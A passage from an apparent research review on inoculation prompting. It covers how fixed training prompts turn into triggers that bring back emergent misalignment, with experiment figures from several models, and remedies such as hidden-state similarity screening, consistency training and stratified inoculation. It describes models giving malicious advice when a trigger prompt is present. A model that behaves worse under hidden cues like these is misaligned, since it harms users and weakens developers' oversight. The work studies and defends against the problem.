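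The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made the name reappear, in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. This is weak evidence that inoculation caused the problem, because the same prompt raised the rate to 69% in models trained without inoculation. The results for "Never adopt any unexpected characters" are stronger evidence, because this prompt means the opposite of the inoculation prompt but also produced the name at substantial rates.

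How broad a trigger is depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt. When the researchers instead asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might have given, the name never appeared without a prompt. It appeared in about 90% of answers with the exact prompt, and otherwise only with close paraphrases. Developers therefore can't assume that a trigger will be as broad or narrow as one they have seen in another model.

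### Training on a model's own answers

Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train its Claude models. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own answers, called on-policy data, and writes out its reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether either feature reduces conditional misalignment.

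They asked models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned each model on either its own wrong answers or another model's, using the same request as the inoculation prompt. They kept only answers that met an arbitrary rule, such as containing no word that starts with "a", so that the models would still have something to learn. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

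| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

GPT-4.1 had a shorter inoculation prompt and a different rule for selecting answers, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. When it learned from its own answers, it also gave no misaligned answers when the prompt was replaced with a harmless variant or one with the opposite meaning.

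Qwen's lack of improvement may be due to how the researchers selected its answers. In another experiment, they ranked answers from five models by how probable each answer was under the model to be trained. After training on the most probable answers, Qwen gave misaligned answers 2.7% of the time, compared with 15.8% after training on the fourth-ranked answers. For DeepSeek, the figures were 0.2% and 8.7%. So an answer's source may matter less than its probability under the model being trained, as the explanation for inoculation would predict.

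Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. The researchers had Qwen reason before giving its wrong answers, then fine-tuned DeepSeek on them. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time when the researchers removed the reasoning from its training data and 3.1% when they kept it. The reasoning often includes the explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, which is an innocent reason to give one. An earlier DeepSeek model trained on Qwen's answers had a rate of 18.4%, but Qwen gave those answers without reasoning and they were selected by a different rule, so the fall from 18.4% to 3.1% overstates the effect of the reasoning text.

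These experiments suggest that training on a model's own answers explains part of the difference between Anthropic's results and the high rates of undesired behavior under triggers, although none of them used reinforcement learning.

### Predicting triggers from hidden states

Developers can't test every possible prompt, so they need a way to find likely triggers. Comparing the wording of prompts can miss some, because "You write secure code" shares few words with "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

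Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the model's internal activity instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at a given token. The researchers recorded it at the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything. They then measured how similar it was to the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples:

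similarity = cos(h, μ) = (h · μ) / (|h| |μ|)

Here h is the hidden state for the new prompt and μ is the training average. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged this result over one set of questions, then used a different set to measure how often each prompt triggered the behavior.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained five versions of each on different kinds of harmful advice, always with an inoculation prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers also trained models on answers in capital letters, with a prompt that asked for capitals.

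The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when a measure puts the prompts in exactly the same order as their strength as triggers.

| Behavior and model size | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

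The negative correlations for capital letters probably come from prompts that forbid capitals. These prompts closely resemble the inoculation prompt in wording, but a model that follows them won't use capitals.

Some of the prompts openly asked for bad advice, so part of the correlation for misalignment may reflect models following instructions. The study also doesn't show that similar hidden states cause the behavior, because the researchers didn't change the hidden states to see what happened. Developers could still use the measure for screening. They could compute it for thousands of prompts without generating answers, then test the prompts with the highest similarity. They would need to know which training examples were bad, and they would miss any trigger that wasn't in their list of prompts.

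### What a fixed prompt does to other traits

A prompt on every training example, like the fixed prefix on medical textbooks, can become associated with everything the examples have in common, including the traits developers want to keep. Inoculation can therefore seem better at suppressing an undesired trait than it is, because any fixed prompt would have produced some of the reduction.

Suppose a model shows an undesired trait in 60% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning, but in only 10% if every training example included an inoculation prompt. The prompt seems to account for a drop of 50 percentage points. If adding an irrelevant sentence about honey to every example would have reduced the rate to 40%, then 20 of those points come from the change between training and testing, and only the other 30 depend on what the inoculation prompt asks for.

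Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested such irrelevant sentences in seven settings from the two founding papers. Two of the settings had two versions, which made nine comparisons. The sentences moderately or strongly suppressed at least some traits in seven of them, and in a few cases they worked about as well as a real inoculation prompt. The real prompts also weakened the desired trait in six of the nine comparisons. Even replacing one neutral system prompt with another between training and testing could make emergent misalignment look weaker.

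These results seem to conflict with both papers that introduced inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions were much less effective than inoculation prompts, and Tan and colleagues found that adding a meaningless string to every example did not prevent misalignment from insecure code. The effect of irrelevant prompts probably depends on the setting. Riché and nielsrolf found that irrelevant sentences strengthened both traits on new kinds of questions in one of their settings, which taught Spanish and capital letters. They also trained only one model for each condition, so some differences may be due to chance. They conclude that inoculation has an effect of its own, but that researchers should measure it by comparing inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones.

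An inoculation prompt that describes the training answers exactly can also suppress too much. With that prompt, the model can already produce those answers, so it learns little from them, whether good or bad. A low rate of bad behavior would then show only that the model had learned very little.

The most direct way to weaken a behavior's tie to a fixed prompt is to vary the prompt's wording. Riché and nielsrolf used up to several thousand paraphrases of an inoculation prompt. In a setting that taught French and capital letters, the desired trait (French) came back while the undesired one (capital letters) stayed suppressed. But in most other settings, the undesired trait came back too. For insecure code, the paraphrases removed the protection against emergent misalignment altogether. Paraphrasing therefore helps show how much a result depends on one wording, but it is an unreliable remedy.

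### Consistency training

Developers can also train a model to respond to a prompt containing a trigger as it would if the trigger were absent. Gautam and Shah (2026) tested this method on inoculated models, and the work also appears in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026).

1. Ask an inoculated model about 200 questions without the inoculation prompt, and save its answers.
2. Put the inoculation prompt before the same questions.
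3. Train the model once on these pairs, so that it learns to give the saved answers despite the prompt.

The three models tested had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and each had been trained with an inoculation prompt to give dangerous advice on extreme sports. This prompt made 28.9% to 40.4% of answers misaligned before consistency training and close to none afterwards. Training on 200 ordinary instructions and answers reduced misalignment only partly, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

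The models also became safer under other prompts. Gautam and Shah tried 17 of these, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and personas such as an extreme-sports professional who skips disclaimers. For the models trained on sports advice, none of the paraphrases or personas produced more than 3% misaligned answers. For models trained on bad medical or financial advice, no prompt produced more than 4% except the strongest, an open request for a malicious assistant.

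Consistency training needs few resources, but it trains the model to copy its own answers to prompts without the trigger. If inoculation has left some bad behavior in those answers, the new training data will contain it too. Developers also have to know a trigger before they can train against it, and the 17 prompts can't show whether other kinds of trigger remain.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes another way to supplement inoculation, by mixing examples of a model reporting on itself into the training data. In tests on GPT-4.1, this also reduced misalignment in response to prompts related to the inoculation prompt.

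### Contrasting prompts on safe examples

The remedies so far work around a gap in the training data, which never shows what the model should do without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues fill this gap by giving safe examples different prompts, a method they call stratified inoculation prompting.

Their training sets have 5,000 places. Examples with the undesired trait fill 3,750 of these and always carry the inoculation prompt. Only 250 different safe examples fill the other 1,250, so each appears about five times. In one of the five settings, the desired trait is writing in French and the undesired trait is writing in capitals. The safe examples there carry four kinds of prompt:

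- a neutral instruction to be a supportive assistant
- an irrelevant fact about snow leopards
- a request for lowercase letters
- an instruction not to obey the inoculation prompt, which it quotes

The last two are especially useful because they resemble the inoculation prompt but come with safe answers. Across the five settings, average leakage under prompts that didn't ask for the undesired trait fell to about that of a model trained only on safe examples, and the model kept more of the desired trait than with ordinary inoculation. Using the same neutral prompt for every safe example restored much of the desired trait but reduced leakage only modestly, so the variety of prompts matters.

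Repeating safe examples helped even when only 1% of the data was safe. Repetition mainly reduced leakage, but retaining the desired trait depended more on having many different safe examples.

A later paper with the same title, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), found that the trigger in its French setting depended on the prompt's exact wording, not just its meaning. The model scored 90.6 out of 100 for capital letters under the exact inoculation prompt, but 14.0 under other requests for capitals. In the settings with harmful advice, among prompts that didn't ask for the trait, it still leaked most under those with the same structure as the inoculation prompt.

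#### Two kinds of labeling error

To use this method, developers have to decide which examples are safe. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced two kinds of mistakes to see how much each mattered.

| Error | Places affected at a 10% error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad example treated as safe | 125 | More leakage, and more of the undesired trait in ordinary use |
| Safe example given the inoculation prompt | 375 | Little change in leakage or the desired trait |

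Giving a bad example an ordinary prompt does more harm than giving a safe example the inoculation prompt, because it directly teaches the model to misbehave in ordinary use. The second error only teaches the model that bad behavior doesn't always follow the inoculation prompt, which weakens the trigger. The researchers recommend treating an example as safe only when the classifier is confident, and giving the inoculation prompt to all other examples.

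This advice may not hold for quality tokens. In these experiments, each safe answer had a bad counterpart to the same question, and the researchers chose the mistakes at random, so the misplaced safe examples had no distinctive topic or dialect. A real scorer's mistakes may cluster in text about one group, and giving all doubtful text the negative token would then increase topic avoidance. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers' errors may be less random than those in their experiments.

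### What carries over to special tokens

O'Brien and colleagues, who had tried and failed to confine unsafe behavior to contexts marked by a new symbol, also tested which cues trigger that behavior. They had trained the model with several system prompts containing the symbol, including one that used it to describe the assistant's current environment. Three new prompts without the symbol all increased misalignment. Replacing the symbol with English synonyms, or negating the training prompt, also often produced misaligned answers, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

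The symbol always appeared inside an English sentence in training, so the model may have learned the sentence's wording as a cue. A bare token like those Korbak and colleagues used avoids this, but the topic, format and style of the text after it can still become cues.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that contrasting examples matter more than whether a marker has a meaning. They trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs with a meaningless string in the request and 6,000 secure programs without it. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the string was present. The same kind of string did not prevent misalignment when every training example was insecure and included it. With examples of both kinds, the string was the main feature that distinguished them, so the model could learn to rely on it.

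Dymkiewicz and colleagues used contrasting examples to restrict an inoculation prompt to users with a password. Bad examples included the prompt and the correct password, while some safe examples included the prompt with a wrong password or none. One of the passwords was an unused token from the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, which worked about as well as rare ordinary tokens. Developers can remove such a token from users' input before it reaches the model. The undesired trait appeared much more often with the correct password than with any of the near misses they tried. But in some settings, the password brought out part of the trait even without the inoculation prompt.

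These experiments support three conclusions about conditioning tokens:

- A token without prior meaning can control a behavior if good examples without it resemble the bad examples that carry it.
- Other cues in the prompt can still bring out the behavior when the token is absent.
- Blocking the negative token, as Korbak and colleagues did during generation, does nothing about those cues.

It is less clear how strong the effect would be in a model trained with quality tokens from the start of pretraining. Such a model sees far more varied text, usually including good and bad examples on the same topics, which should weaken misleading cues. Users also supply a positive token, whereas the inoculated models had no marker for good behavior. But people wrote nearly all of the pretraining text, and Dubiński and colleagues found stronger triggers when fine-tuning used text the model was unlikely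 to write. They fine-tuned a model whose behavior was already settled, so the result may not apply to one learning from scratch.

Nobody has tested hidden-state similarity or consistency training on quality tokens either. Hidden-state similarity should be easy to adapt, since developers could compare a new prompt with contexts in which the negative token appeared. Consistency training needs more care, because if a model learned to respond identically to the negative and positive tokens, they would no longer distinguish good text from bad, and classifier-free guidance would have no difference to amplify. Developers would need to train against the accidental cues instead, for example by putting a coding template before ordinary questions and using the model's good answers to the plain versions as targets.
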